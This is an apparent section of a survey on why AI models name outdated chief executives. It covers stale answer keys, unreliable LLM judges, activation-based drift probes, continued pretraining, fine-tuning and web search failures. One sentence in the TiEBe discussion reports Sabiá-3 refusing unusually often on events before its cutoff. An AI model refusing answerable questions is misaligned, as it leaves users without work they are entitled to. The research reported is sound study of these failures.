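(1/*N*) × Σ [ key answer ≠ current answer ]

The bracket equals 1 when the two answers differ and 0 when they agree. As of 19 July 2025, the share ranged from 24% for Natural Questions to 64% for BoolQ, both released in 2019. One answer key from 2023 still listed China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answered "India" was marked wrong. Depending on the model and the question set, 8–24% of all replies to these questions were up to date but marked wrong.

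Some of the figures are probably too high. BoolQ's questions have yes-or-no answers, so two unrelated sets of answers would disagree about half the time, and a disagreement of 64% suggests a fault in the comparison as well as changes in the world. The results for GPT-4o-mini are also suspicious. On Natural Questions, 24.06% of its replies were up to date but marked wrong, while the key was outdated for 24.19% of the questions. If both figures are right, the model gave the current answer to almost every question whose answer had changed. Jiang and colleagues had used the same model to extract the current answers from the search results, which may explain why its replies matched them so often. A model that helped build a key should not be tested against it.

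*PAT-Questions* stores a Wikidata query with each question instead of a fixed answer. It has 6,172 questions, including some about the heads of companies. Running the queries again fetches whatever Wikidata contains that day, so nobody has to rewrite the answer key. Meem and colleagues checked the answers to 1,000 questions by hand and planned to refresh the whole set every quarter.

They also kept answer keys for two dates, December 2021 and December 2023, which helps separate outdated knowledge from missing knowledge. On the simpler questions, GPT-3.5, with a cutoff of January 2022, scored 13.6% against the older key and 11.7% against the newer one. It got most of these facts wrong even for the month before its cutoff, so outdated knowledge explains only a small part of its failure. A test of executive names can do the same by scoring every reply twice, once against the record on the model's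 cutoff date and once against the record on the day of the question.

Just over half of the questions involve the previous holder of the position. If the question were "Who ran Home Depot before its current chief executive?", the right answer would now be Ted Decker. A model that still takes Decker for the current chief executive would answer "Craig Menear", which is also one step behind.

A self-updating answer key is only as current as Wikidata, and Meem and colleagues acknowledge that delays there can leave some answers out of date. For a few hundred companies, a workable routine is to rerun the queries before each test, check any changes against filings, and search the filings for handovers that Wikidata missed. The tester should also save a dated copy of the key so that later readers can tell whether a model's score fell because the model changed or because the companies changed executives.

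### Using a model as the judge

Many testers ask a second model to score the replies. This judge is good at recognising that "Edward P. Decker" and "Ted Decker" are the same person, but *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, November 2026) found that such judges are much less dependable at deciding whether an answer is still current.

One test used internet standards, which are numbered documents that sometimes replace one another. The publisher's index lists every replacement, so the right answers were known. For each of 48 replacements, four judges received an answer that cited the old document, along with the titles, dates and summaries of both documents. When the judges also had a line from the correct index, they caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations.

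The researchers then removed half of the replacements from the index, so it listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 outdated citations each judge caught.

| Judge | Documents only | With the incomplete index | With the index labelled an unverified note | With a warning that the index is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 18 | 22 |
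| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

All four judges did worse with the incomplete index than with no index, and they raised no objection in most of the cases they missed. Changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not help them catch the cases they had missed because of the index.

A warning helped three of the judges, but it also brought back false alarms. The test included 48 documents that a newer document had updated but not replaced. GPT-5.5 wrongly classified 8 of them as replaced when it had the warning, and none when it had the index without a warning. A judge checking executive names would make the same kind of mistake if it read about Home Depot's new president, or about Decker's leave, and concluded that the chief executive had changed.

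The test used 48 pairs of technical documents and didn't cover companies, and newer models have since replaced at least two of the judges. Still, Wikidata has the kind of gap that misled the judges. If its entry for Home Depot lacked McPhail, a judge given that entry might well accept the answer "Ted Decker", even if it also had the press release.

It is safer to have an ordinary program compare dates and to use the judge only to match names. If the judge must decide whether an answer is current, it should read the filing, and its scoring form should include an option for marking that the record and the documents disagree. When Shah, Kakade and Patel added that option, Gemini 3.1 Pro used it for 14 of the 24 outdated citations, but the other three judges rarely or never did. The tester should therefore read a sample of the answers the judge accepted, as well as those it rejected.

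## Can a model tell that its own answer may be out of date?

A model can only partly tell that its answer may be out of date. Researchers have found a signal inside several small models that predicts whether a fact has changed since the training cutoff, but the models' answers seldom reflect it. A model usually gives a former chief executive's name as fluently as a current one's.

### Why confidence is a poor guide

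An obvious check is to measure how sure the model is of its answer. One common measure is entropy, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one option and high when it spreads it over many:

entropy = −Σ *p* × ln *p*

In the Brantwick Foods example, a model that gives Helen Marsh a probability of 90% and David Reyes 10% has an entropy of 0.33. If Reyes instead takes over a month after the cutoff, every sentence in the training text names Marsh, so the model gives her a probability close to 100% and the entropy is close to zero. The model is therefore most certain when the change happened too late to appear in its training text.

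Elbadry and colleagues measured the effect in six small chat models. They flagged answers with entropy above the 80th percentile and looked at facts that had changed since the cutoff. This method missed 55% of the answers naming someone who had left office before the cutoff. Almost a third of these outdated answers had lower entropy than the median correct answer. Asking the same question several times and looking for disagreement doesn't help much either, because a model tends to repeat the outdated name.

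### A classifier that reads the model's activations

The same researchers then trained what they call a drift probe. They took the activations *h* at one layer, at the first token of the model's answer, and computed

score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *w* contains one weight for each number in *h*, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* so that the score is high for facts that have drifted and low for the rest. The model's own weights do not change.

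The data were 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts, with answer histories from an April 2026 copy of Wikidata. The researchers trained the probe on the questions about 80% of the facts and tested it on the questions about the other 20%, so it could not succeed by memorizing facts.

A subtler problem was that each question named a year, as in "Who governs Pennsylvania in 2024?" Questions about drifted facts mostly concerned years after the cutoff, so a probe could do well just by detecting the year. The researchers therefore trained and tested the probe only on questions about years after each model's cutoff year, which left between 1,136 and 1,994 questions per model.

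AUROC here is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen drifted fact a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one. The probe's AUROC was 0.94–0.98 with all years included. With only the later years, it was 0.80–0.93, with an average of 0.87.

Methods based on correctness, uncertainty or consistency averaged between 0.49 and 0.56, close to chance. Elbadry and colleagues point out that the comparison is uneven, because only their probe learned from examples of drift. The result still shows that signs of doubt in a model are a poor way to detect that a fact has changed.

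A model can't contain news of an appointment made after its training text ended, so the probe must be detecting signs that a change is likely. A football coach rarely lasts ten years, for example, and a governor's term has a known end. To see how well such regularities predict a change, the researchers scored each fact by 1 − exp(−*ρt*), where *ρ* is how many times per year the post changed hands before the cutoff and *t* is the time from the cutoff to the year in the question. This is the formula used earlier to estimate the share of outdated names, but with a separate rate for each fact. The score can be computed without access to the model. On facts that had changed at least once before the cutoff, it reached an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.91 for the probe.

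In another test, pairs of models with different training cutoffs were given the same questions about posts that got a new holder between the two cutoffs. These posts had drifted (changed since the cutoff) for the older model but not for the newer one. The older model's probe gave the higher score in 97.5–99.8% of comparisons. Each probe was trained on labels for its own model's cutoff, so the labels may explain part of the difference.

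### Choosing which answers to check

A drift score could help a business decide which answers to look up when it can't check them all. Elbadry and colleagues simulated this by checking the 20% of answers that each rule ranked as most suspect. The last column of the table applies their percentages to the 500 large American companies, where checking 20% means 100 checks. About 33 of these companies will have changed chief executive since GPT-6 Astra's cutoff.

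| Rule for choosing answers | Stale facts caught | Outdated names caught, out of 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Drift probe | 63% | 21 |
| Past rate of change | 49% | 16 |
| Entropy of the first token | 45% | 15 |
| Similar probe trained on correctness | 29% | 10 |
| Random choice | 20% | 7 |

The last column is only an illustration, because nobody has tested the probe on GPT-6 Astra or confirmed that it works as well for chief executives. The simulation also replaced every checked answer with the right one, but a real search could fail.

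Entropy did better in the simulation than its near-chance AUROC suggests, probably because the simulation counted outdated answers, while the AUROC test covered every drifted fact, however the model answered. The probe's advantage was much smaller for posts with no recorded change before the cutoff, where it caught 48% of stale facts and entropy caught 44%. For those posts, the past-rate rule did no better than random choice.

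### Why the conflict detector failed where the probe worked

Like the drift probe, the classifier that *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* trained to detect temporal conflicts used activations, but it did little better than chance. The drift probe predicts whether a post has changed hands since the cutoff, while the classifier looks for a preference between two names the model has already learned. General facts about a post, such as how often it changes hands, help to predict a change. A model's preference between two names probably depends on how much of its training text was about each person, which varies from company to company. Conflicts were also rare, at 2–7% of the test records, so the classifier had few examples to learn from.

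A good drift probe should therefore not flag a temporal conflict, such as GPT-6 Astra naming Doug McMillon as Walmart's CEO, because the post has not drifted. This held for the six models in Elbadry and colleagues' experiment. A negative score, before σ is applied, predicts no change. For Llama-2, outdated answers had an average score of +4.1 when the fact had drifted and −5.7 when it had not.

The researchers treat this as evidence that the probe responds to change rather than to old names. But it is a serious gap for anyone trying to catch wrong names, because in five of the six models, outdated answers were more common for facts that had not drifted. Google's Gemma-2-9B gave 545 outdated answers for facts that had not drifted and 127 for facts that had. Some of the 545 came from questions about past years, so the imbalance may be smaller for questions about the present.

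### How far the result applies to company leaders

The probe needs the model's activations, so OpenAI or Anthropic could build one for its own models, but their customers could not. The developer would not need to know the exact cutoff. When Elbadry and colleagues allowed for an error of up to a year either way in the cutoff, the AUROC on a larger set of relations fell only from 0.88 to 0.84. The six models have between 2 and 9 billion parameters, and the latest cutoff among them is June 2024.

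The main experiment has no questions about chief executives. Its two business relations, chairs and owners, were the hardest. The table gives AUROC averaged over the six models for facts that had changed at least once before the cutoff.

| Question about | Past rate of change | Drift probe |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of government | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Head coaches | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Chairs | 0.72 | 0.87 |
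| Owners | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The researchers extended their work to 18 relations, three of which they group as "corporate leadership". One is presumably the chair, but they don't name the other two, so chief executives may or may not be included. To test whether the probe transfers to new kinds of fact, they trained it on 17 relations and tested it on the one left out. It scored 0.78–0.86 on the corporate leadership relations, which suggests it would work to some degree on chief executives even without training on them.

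The probe would probably do worse on obscure companies. The researchers counted how often each fact's office-holders appeared near a date or a word such as "former" in Dolma, a public collection of training text. The probe's AUROC was 0.95 for the quarter of facts with the most such mentions and 0.78 for the quarter with the fewest.

### Warnings and refusals

Someone using a chatbot sees only the answer, so the signal helps them only if the model adds a warning or declines to answer. The most recent studies found models that did neither. Of the 20 models in Phan and Nguyen's test that knew of Vietnam's reform, 14 gave only the old province, with no sign that it might be outdated, in 14–100% of their answers to plain questions about old addresses. Pęzik and colleagues describe a model that based health guidance on superseded, less protective thresholds, also without expressing doubt. Even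 a warning that gives a date, such as "as of my last update in 2024", can mislead, because models often misreport their own cutoffs.

More capable models are not necessarily better at this. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions where they should abstain, and counted a caveat or an admission of uncertainty as abstaining, as well as "I don't know". One group of questions had answers that had changed after the latest training cutoff of any model tested. On these questions, the more accurate models were less likely to abstain.

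Across all the benchmark's question sets, two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning held back from giving a firm answer 24% less often, on average, than the models they were built from. They sometimes expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a firm answer. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are several generations old, and newer ones may behave differently.

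Models refuse more often when asked about recent events. In *TiEBe*, Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025) asked nine models more than 23,000 questions about notable events since 2015. The models' cutoffs ranged from 2023 to August 2024, and refusals rose sharply in most of them for events from 2023 to 2025. Sabiá-3 also refused unusually often when asked about events before its cutoff, which lowered its score.

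That behaviour may not carry over to chief executives. A model has no ready answer about an unfamiliar event, but when asked who runs Home Depot, it has a very familiar one, Ted Decker. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) tries to train models to decline to answer by rewarding responses such as "No Answer" when a question about time can't be answered. A question about a chief executive has an answer, so a model trained this way could still give the outdated name.

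Developers can also put instructions or facts in the system prompt. According to the programmer Simon Willison, the prompt for Claude 4.6 stated that Donald Trump is the current president and was inaugurated on 20 January 2025. Willison attributes this partly to the model's cutoff. But the training data of the Claude 4.6 models runs to at least August 2025, so they had probably read about the inauguration, and a temporal conflict between older and newer text may be part of the explanation. Adding one president to the prompt is easy, but covering hundreds of company leaders would mean maintaining a long list.

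Such prompts also reach only some users. Anthropic's *System prompts* says the published versions apply to some chats with web search off, and that updates to them do not apply to developers who call the model directly. A company that builds a chatbot on Claude therefore has to write its own warning.

### Classifying the question instead of the answer

A simpler approach is to ignore the model's confidence and check whether the question is one whose answer changes over time. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, collected 4,757 questions, most of them from users of a chat assistant, and had linguists label each answer as stable or changeable. The researchers then asked 12 models to sort the test questions the same way and scored the models by weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both misses and false alarms.

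| Classifier | Score, averaged over seven languages |
|---|---|
| Small classifier trained for the task | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.81 |
| Random guessing | 0.64 |

Confidence was again a weak guide. The models' uncertainty about their answers correlated with the changeability of the question at only 0.17–0.35.

Classifying a question as changeable doesn't show that its answer has changed. Nearly every question about a current chief executive is changeable, so a rule based on question type would add a warning to all of them. Seven months after GPT-6 Astra's cutoff, only about 7% of the 500 large companies should have a new chief executive. If the model's answers were all correct at its cutoff, about 93 of every 100 warnings would appear beside a correct name, and users would soon learn to ignore them.

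The classification is more useful for deciding when to search than when to warn, because an unnecessary search does less harm. GPT-4o appeared to decide when to search this way in 2025. Pletenev and colleagues gave it 400 questions through ChatGPT's website and recorded when it searched. Its searches correlated at 0.66–0.77 with how changeable the answer was, but at no more than 0.36 with any measure of uncertainty.

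Anthropic may have adopted a similar rule for Claude Fable 5. Diffchecker's *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff* is an unofficial copy of an unpublished prompt, so it may be inaccurate. The copied prompt requires the model to search before giving any factual answer about the present, such as "who holds a role", and adds that "Claude's confidence on topics is not an excuse to skip search".

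## Does training on newer text solve the problem?

Training on newer text can correct many outdated names, but only where the handover happened before that text ends. It can also make a model get other things wrong that it used to get right. Developers can pretrain a new model, which means training it from scratch to predict text. They can also continue pretraining an existing model on recent text, or fine-tune one by training it briefly on examples of the facts that have changed.

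Updating a model can take far less text than pretraining it. Meta pretrained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of that model and five others on as little as 6 billion tokens, 0.04% of the amount Meta used for Llama, on one machine with eight graphics processors. Fine-tuning can take even less text. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) used 24 short examples for each fact.

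### Why a gap always remains

OpenAI trained GPT-4o on text up to October 2023, according to its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), and released it on 13 May 2024, according to TechTarget. More than 100 outside testers worked on versions of the model from early March, when the newest training text was already at least four months old.

On 29 January 2025, OpenAI moved GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff from November 2023 to June 2024, according to the release notes quoted in Zenken's *ChatGPT's Knowledge Cutoff Has Moved to June 2024* (2025). The updated model was already seven months out of date at release, about the same as the original. GPT-6.2 Astra's gap of six months is only slightly shorter.

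Developers need time to collect and filter text, train the model, turn it into an assistant and test it. Even if they could do all this overnight, the model's knowledge would keep getting more out of date until the next update.

### Training on what changed in Wikipedia

In *TemporalWiki*, Jang, Ye and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of continued pretraining on GPT-2 Large, a small model with 774 million parameters. They trained it on Wikipedia as of August 2021, then updated it monthly until December. Each month, they trained one version on all of Wikipedia, about 4.6 billion tokens, and another on only the new and changed sentences, about 8% as many tokens.

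The researchers tested each version on facts from Wikidata, sorted by whether they had changed during the month. The table gives each version's perplexity on these facts after the December update (lower is better).

| Monthly update | Time per update | Changed facts | Unchanged facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None since August | none | 452 | 357 |
| All of Wikipedia | 24 hours | 435 | 381 |
| Changes only | 2.5 hours | 365 | 392 |
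| Changes plus a sample of old articles | 6 hours | 323 | 314 |

Training only on the changes taught the model more about changed facts than training on all the text, in about a tenth of the time, but it did worst on unchanged facts. Researchers call this loss forgetting. The same weights store many facts, so adjusting them for one fact can disturb others. Mixing in old articles, known as replay, gave the best results on both kinds of fact, and the survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes it as still widely used and often effective.

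Perplexities in the hundreds are very high, partly because the test items were bare strings of subject, relation and answer. The improvement does not show that the model would have named the right person if asked. Also, some "changed" facts were old ones that Wikidata's volunteers had only just entered.

### Eleven years of web pages

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, tested the idea on 114 Common Crawl collections. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the May 2013 collection, then on the later ones in order, up to July 2024. In the most successful version, half of each month's text was new and half came from earlier months. They also reduced the learning rate, which scales each adjustment to the weights, as training moved to later months.

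The version trained with replay predicted held-out web pages about as well as a series of models retrained from scratch roughly every two years. It used 440 billion tokens, while the series used 1.16 trillion, 2.6 times as many. Without replay, the model forgot much of the older web within a few years.

Replay improved the model's predictions of answers about mathematics but worsened those about PyTorch, a programming library that changes quickly. It may also worsen predictions of chief executives' names, because the old pages that protect a model's general knowledge also contain the names of former executives. Li and colleagues did not test this, and their tests on material from different dates measured only perplexity.

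The model often did best on a given month's Wikipedia facts years after training on that month's pages, as one would expect if text about a change accumulates slowly. This suggests that a model will learn a new chief executive's name less well from one recent batch of pages than from several years of them.

### Answers gained and answers lost

Öncel and colleagues measured answers to questions, which is closer to what a user sees. They trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters only on web pages collected after each model's cutoff. The test questions came from daily news. The table shows the share of questions about events after the cutoff that each of four models newly got right or newly got wrong.

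| Model | True/false: gained | True/false: lost | Multiple choice: gained | Multiple choice: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 25.3% | 13.1% | 11.8% | 6.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 20.6% | 15.6% | 6.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 14.2% | 5.2% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 1.1% |

Across 191 pairs of gains and losses from different models and settings, the researchers fitted this line to the two shares:

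lost = 0.60 × gained + 0.025

The net gain is therefore 0.40 × gained − 0.025, which is positive only when the model gains more than about 6% of the answers. Some of the "lost" answers were probably lucky guesses. A model that guesses on a true/false question before and after training will switch from right to wrong a quarter of the time, so the multiple-choice columns are better evidence of forgetting.

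Knowledge of older events also improved on average in five of the six models. About 60–70% of the web addresses in the new collections had appeared in an earlier one, so much of the text probably worked as replay, exposing the models to older material again. Average accuracy on 13 general tests stayed within one percentage point of the original for every model, although the OLMo models lost up to six points on a test of common sense.

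Training on more text did little to improve performance. A broader collection of 40 billion tokens was no better than the selected 6 billion for two of the three models compared, and performance levelled off within the first third of training. The learning rate mattered more. At a low rate the models learned little, and at a high rate the knowledge they lost caught up with what they gained. The models kept the new knowledge through the later training that turns them into assistants, though one stage reduced the gain in Llama 3.1 8B.

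The Llama models gained least, and their pretraining used the most text. If heavy pretraining makes a model harder to update, the largest commercial models may gain less than these results suggest. But six models are too few to tell whether it does, since they differ in many other ways.

These gains may not extend to chief executives. The training text came from a collection filtered for educational value, which favours pages that teach a subject over commercial ones, so the filter may have removed many announcements of appointments. The questions also covered news events in general, and a model can learn of an appointment but still name the predecessor by default. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) argues from a mathematical analysis that models store facts as frequencies attached to tokens, which would explain why a new name competes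 with an old one that follows the same words.

### Moving a model's answers to a later year

Fine-tuning can help when a model has learned the newer name but tends to give the older one. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) used Wikipedia tables to build about 20,000 questions, each with at least five different answers since 2000. It tested Llama 2 70B, which has a September 2022 cutoff, on the questions without dates. When the model's answers were compared with the correct ones for every year, they matched 2019 best.

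The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 5,000 other questions paired with their 2022 answers. They chose questions for which the model had already produced something close to the 2022 answer in ten attempts, because training on unfamiliar facts can encourage a model to make things up. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure how much the words in an answer overlap with those in the correct one.

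| Version of Llama 2 70B | Score against 2022 answers | Score against the best-matching year |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Question includes the year 2022, with examples | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuned on 2022 answers | 27.9 | 55.4 |

Fine-tuning raised the 2022 score by 62%, even though the test questions still gave no date. The last column barely changed, so the model gave about as many answers that had been right at some time, but more of them were correct for 2022. Fine-tuning on answers from randomly chosen years did not have this effect. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the training brought out knowledge the model already had rather than adding new facts.

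Putting the year in the question worked almost as well as fine-tuning and required no training. Even after fine-tuning, most answers were wrong for 2022. But this test was harder than one about company leaders, because each question had about 17 different answers since 2000, while a large company might have had three or four chief executives. For GPT-6 Astra, this method might replace Doug McMillon with John Furner at Walmart. It could not produce Richard McPhail's name for Home Depot, because that appointment was not in the model's training data.

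### Teaching a new chief executive through a story

If the training text lacks a fact altogether, a developer has to supply it. Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, did this with invented changes. For example, they generated a news story in which the steel magnate Lakshmi Mittal replaces Sundar Pichai as Google's chief executive. One training question asks which Californian city is home to the company that Mittal leads. The answer is still Mountain View, but the model has to use the new fact to reach it.

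The training uses two copies of the same model. The teacher reads the story before answering, while the student usually sees only the question. Training adjusts the student to reduce this penalty at each token, summed over all possible next tokens:

Σ *p*(teacher) × ln( *p*(teacher) / *p*(student) )

The penalty is zero when the student gives every token the same probability as the teacher. If the teacher gives "Mittal" 95% and the student gives it 1%, the penalty is about 4.2, counting all other tokens as one alternative. The student can reduce the penalty only by storing the story's content in its weights.

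The researchers compared this method with ordinary fine-tuning on direct questions and answers. The table shows Qwen3-32B's accuracy on 38 realistic changes, including new company leaders and headquarters, when the model answered without step-by-step reasoning.

| Question | Ordinary fine-tuning | Stories and multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the new fact in different words | 100% | 99.4% |
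| Requires one new fact as a step | 86.5% | 93.8% |
| Requires two or three new facts | 36.5% | 71.9% |
| Asks about related facts that did not change | 88.4% | 90.4% |

Both methods taught the model the new name. They differed on questions that relied on the name indirectly, although only 32 questions combined several facts. Both methods also reduced the model's accuracy on questions about unchanged facts, which was 97% before the training.

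Replacing the stories with one-sentence facts lowered the scores. Given only one sentence, the teacher model sometimes reasoned that it had to accept the user's claim "even if it's conflicting with real-world knowledge", and the student model learned to treat the new fact as a temporary instruction.

Changes that strongly contradicted the model's earlier training were harder to teach. On a set of implausible changes, accuracy on multi-step questions fell from 89% to 44% when the model reasoned step by step, because its reasoning led back to the old information. Training the student on the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers raised accuracy to 83%, but made results worse for realistic changes. A new chief executive is usually a realistic change, so training on answers alone would probably work better for it.

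### Why one repeated sentence teaches so little

If a developer trains a model on "Richard McPhail is the chief executive of Home Depot" again and again, the model can lower its training loss by learning only to continue that exact sentence. Varied text, such as an account of McPhail succeeding Decker or a question about who now signs the shareholder letter, makes the model produce or use the fact after many different openings.

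O'Neill and colleagues tested this on Qwen3 models with invented facts, such as a metal that melts when it gets cold. After training on one repeated sentence, a model could often state the fact but not apply it. For example, it might not work out that a container made of the metal could not hold liquid nitrogen. The share of answers that at least stated the fact was 26–28 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. After training on 24 varied examples, the difference was 3–4 points. Training on the repeated sentence for eight times as long did not consistently improve the model's ability to apply the fact.

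Repetition also caused more forgetting. The researchers taught a model with 4 billion parameters 20 facts, one after another, and then asked about the first 19. It answered 1% of the questions correctly after learning from repeated sentences and 46% after learning from varied examples. In another experiment, they taught the model one fact and then ten more. Regardless of how it had learned the first fact, the model kept 8–9% of its answers about that fact when the later ones came as repeated sentences and 44–48% when they came as varied examples.

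For many of the forgotten facts, the probability of the original statement often remained well above its level before training, but the model answered with a more recently taught fact. Varied examples may work better partly because they change the weights less, since repeating one sentence pushes the weights in much the same direction each time. O'Neill and colleagues did not control for the size of these changes.

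Even training on varied examples lowered the model's score on unrelated tasks, from 81% to 62% after 20 facts. Gao and colleagues found no loss on a general knowledge test, but they used a model eight times as large and taught it the changes together.

### A company whose leader has just changed

Home Depot's new chief executive, McPhail, has been in office for less than two weeks. No current model with a published cutoff has text that recent, and Home Depot can't retrain ChatGPT or Claude. If OpenAI again takes six months from cutoff to release, its first model trained on text from late November will arrive in late May 2027. Its training data will include about two weeks of news about McPhail as chief executive or successor, compared with more than four years of articles that call Decker chief executive. At the 2025 rate of turnover, about 29 of the 500 large American companies will have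 changed chief executive between the new cutoff and the model's release.

A business that runs its own open model could train it today to give McPhail's name, using a few dozen varied examples. The business would then have to check that the model still named other companies' leaders correctly, and repeat the work after each handover. Training on newer text is more useful for older changes such as Walmart's, because the next round of text will include most of a year of articles that call Furner the chief executive.

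## Does web search or document retrieval solve the problem?

Web search corrects many outdated answers, including those about changes made after a model's training text ended, but it doesn't reliably produce the current name. A model whose training text ended in April 2026 can read in December that Richard McPhail runs Home Depot. The assistant must first decide to search, then write a query, fetch, rank and read pages, and compose a reply. A mistake at any of these steps can lead it to name the former chief executive, Ted Decker.

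To measure how much search helps, Hu, Singh and colleagues asked 13 models 144 questions with fast-changing answers, first with search off and then with it on (*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, October 2026). The table gives the accuracy of five of the models.

| Model | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34% | 65% |
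| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26% | 49% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17% | 40% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15% | 17% |

Many of these questions required several facts, and writers had revised each question in one set until leading models failed it. A question about one chief executive is simpler, so search probably does better on it than these figures suggest.

Of the 144 questions, 49 come from FreshQA, the question set of *FreshLLMs* (2023), an early paper on adding search results to a model's prompt. FreshQA has about 600 questions, and people update the answers by hand, according to *OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025). *OKBench* used a model to write 2,350 new questions from a single day's news, and found that retrieval narrowed the gap between small and large models.

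### Deciding whether to search

On 3 January 2026 the United States captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Hours later the magazine Wired asked several assistants about it, and ChatGPT, in a version with a cutoff of September 2024, replied "That didn't happen." Journalism researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026).

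OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center blames routing, the automatic decision about whether a question needs a search. Assistants do not search for every question because searching takes computing power and slows the reply. Developers do not disclose how their assistants decide when to search. The Tow Center calls the failure a product defect because OpenAI advertises search as a way to get current answers.

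Wired had called such answers "expected behavior" for a model with a cutoff date. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, argues in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that language models on their own are inevitably stuck at the time of their training. In his view, search is an unreliable addition that companies keep patching.

Marcus is right about a model with search off, but people were using a product that could search. He also reports that Claude and Google's assistant handled the question properly that morning, so the news was already available. The Tow Center's case for routing is plausible but rests on one repeated question. By 5 January there was far more coverage, and Marcus found that ChatGPT's error seemed to have disappeared within a couple of hours, so OpenAI may have changed something in between. Perplexity, which promises answers from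 the live web, made the same mistake as ChatGPT. Its spokesperson told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so had given it fewer computing resources.

The Home Depot question contains no hint of recent news, and a system that searches only when the model is unsure would also skip the search, because the model is confident that the answer is Ted Decker. Searching whenever the answer can change, as GPT-4o seemed to do in 2025, would avoid that mistake. But this rule could still miss a request such as "Draft a letter to the chief executive of Home Depot", where the name is only a detail of a writing task.

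### Writing the query and fetching pages

The model writes the search query, so the query can contain outdated information. "Home Depot CEO December 2026" should find the November news. "Home Depot CEO Ted Decker" will mostly find pages from Decker's four years as CEO, and a query with the wrong year may return no pages about McPhail.

The search tool matters as well. Hu and colleagues gave two of their models several tools and compared the accuracy.

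| Search tool | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 17% |
| DuckDuckGo | 36% | 32% |
| Tavily | 41% | 40% |
| Anthropic's search | 43% | 47% |
| OpenAI's search | 70% | 42% |

GPT-5.4 did worse with any other company's search than with no search. One possible reason is that OpenAI trained it to work with its own tool. Another is that poor search results displaced some answers the model already knew, since most of the questions concerned 2025 and its cutoff was August of that year. A business that connects a strong model to a cheaper search service could therefore get more wrong answers than it would without search. Finished products can also fail even when they search, as Copilot did in the July 2026 test of assistants.

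### Ranking the pages

A search usually finds more pages than the model will read, so software ranks them. One common method converts the question and each page into lists of numbers and calculates their cosine similarity, which is high when two texts have similar meanings.

Ranking search results by similarity to the query does not separate old news from new. In 2022, the Associated Press ran the headline "Home Depot Names Executive Ted Decker as New CEO". The headline of Jansen (2026), *Home Depot names longtime company vet as CEO*, is nearly the same but doesn't name the new CEO. A ranking based on headlines could easily put the 2022 article first.

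Businesses that search their own documents have the same problem, and they often have fewer new pages to correct it. A supplier's files may hold four years of letters to Ted Decker and nothing about McPhail.

### Reading pages that disagree

Suppose the model receives the right page along with several old ones. Hu and colleagues found that the leading models failed most often at this stage. They traced each wrong answer with two tests:

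- **Did the search find the evidence?** They checked whether the results included the reference pages or others with the same facts. If not, another model judged whether the queries had been reasonable, to decide whether the query or the search tool was at fault.
- **Could the model use the evidence?** They gave the model only the reference pages and asked again. A wrong answer counted as a failure of interpretation. If the answer was right, they added the other search results and asked once more. A wrong answer at that point counted as distraction.

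The reading stage was involved in 89% of GPT-5.4's failures and 100% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The query or the search was involved in 28% and 23%, respectively. These percentages add up to more than 100% for each model because one wrong answer could involve both kinds of failure. Distraction was the main cause, though misreading became more common on harder questions. Two human reviewers agreed closely with the automatic diagnoses.

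These percentages come from few cases. Together with the reported significance levels, they imply totals of 18 failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini, although the models gave 43 and 51 answers that counted as wrong. The researchers had first excluded cases where the answer key or the scoring was at fault, and 86% of the faults in the key arose because facts or web pages had changed. If faults in the key or the scoring explain all the missing cases, GPT-5.4's accuracy with search could have been as high as 87%.

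Next, the researchers built fixed sets of pages to find out what distracts a model. Each set included the right pages and up to 20 others. Home Depot can illustrate the four kinds of misleading page:

- an outdated page, such as a 2023 profile of Decker as chief executive
- a related page that answers a different question, such as a report that Ann-Marie Campbell is the new president
- a republished page, such as the 2023 profile with a December 2026 date
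- an invented page that gives a false name

| Pages added to the right ones | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 70% |
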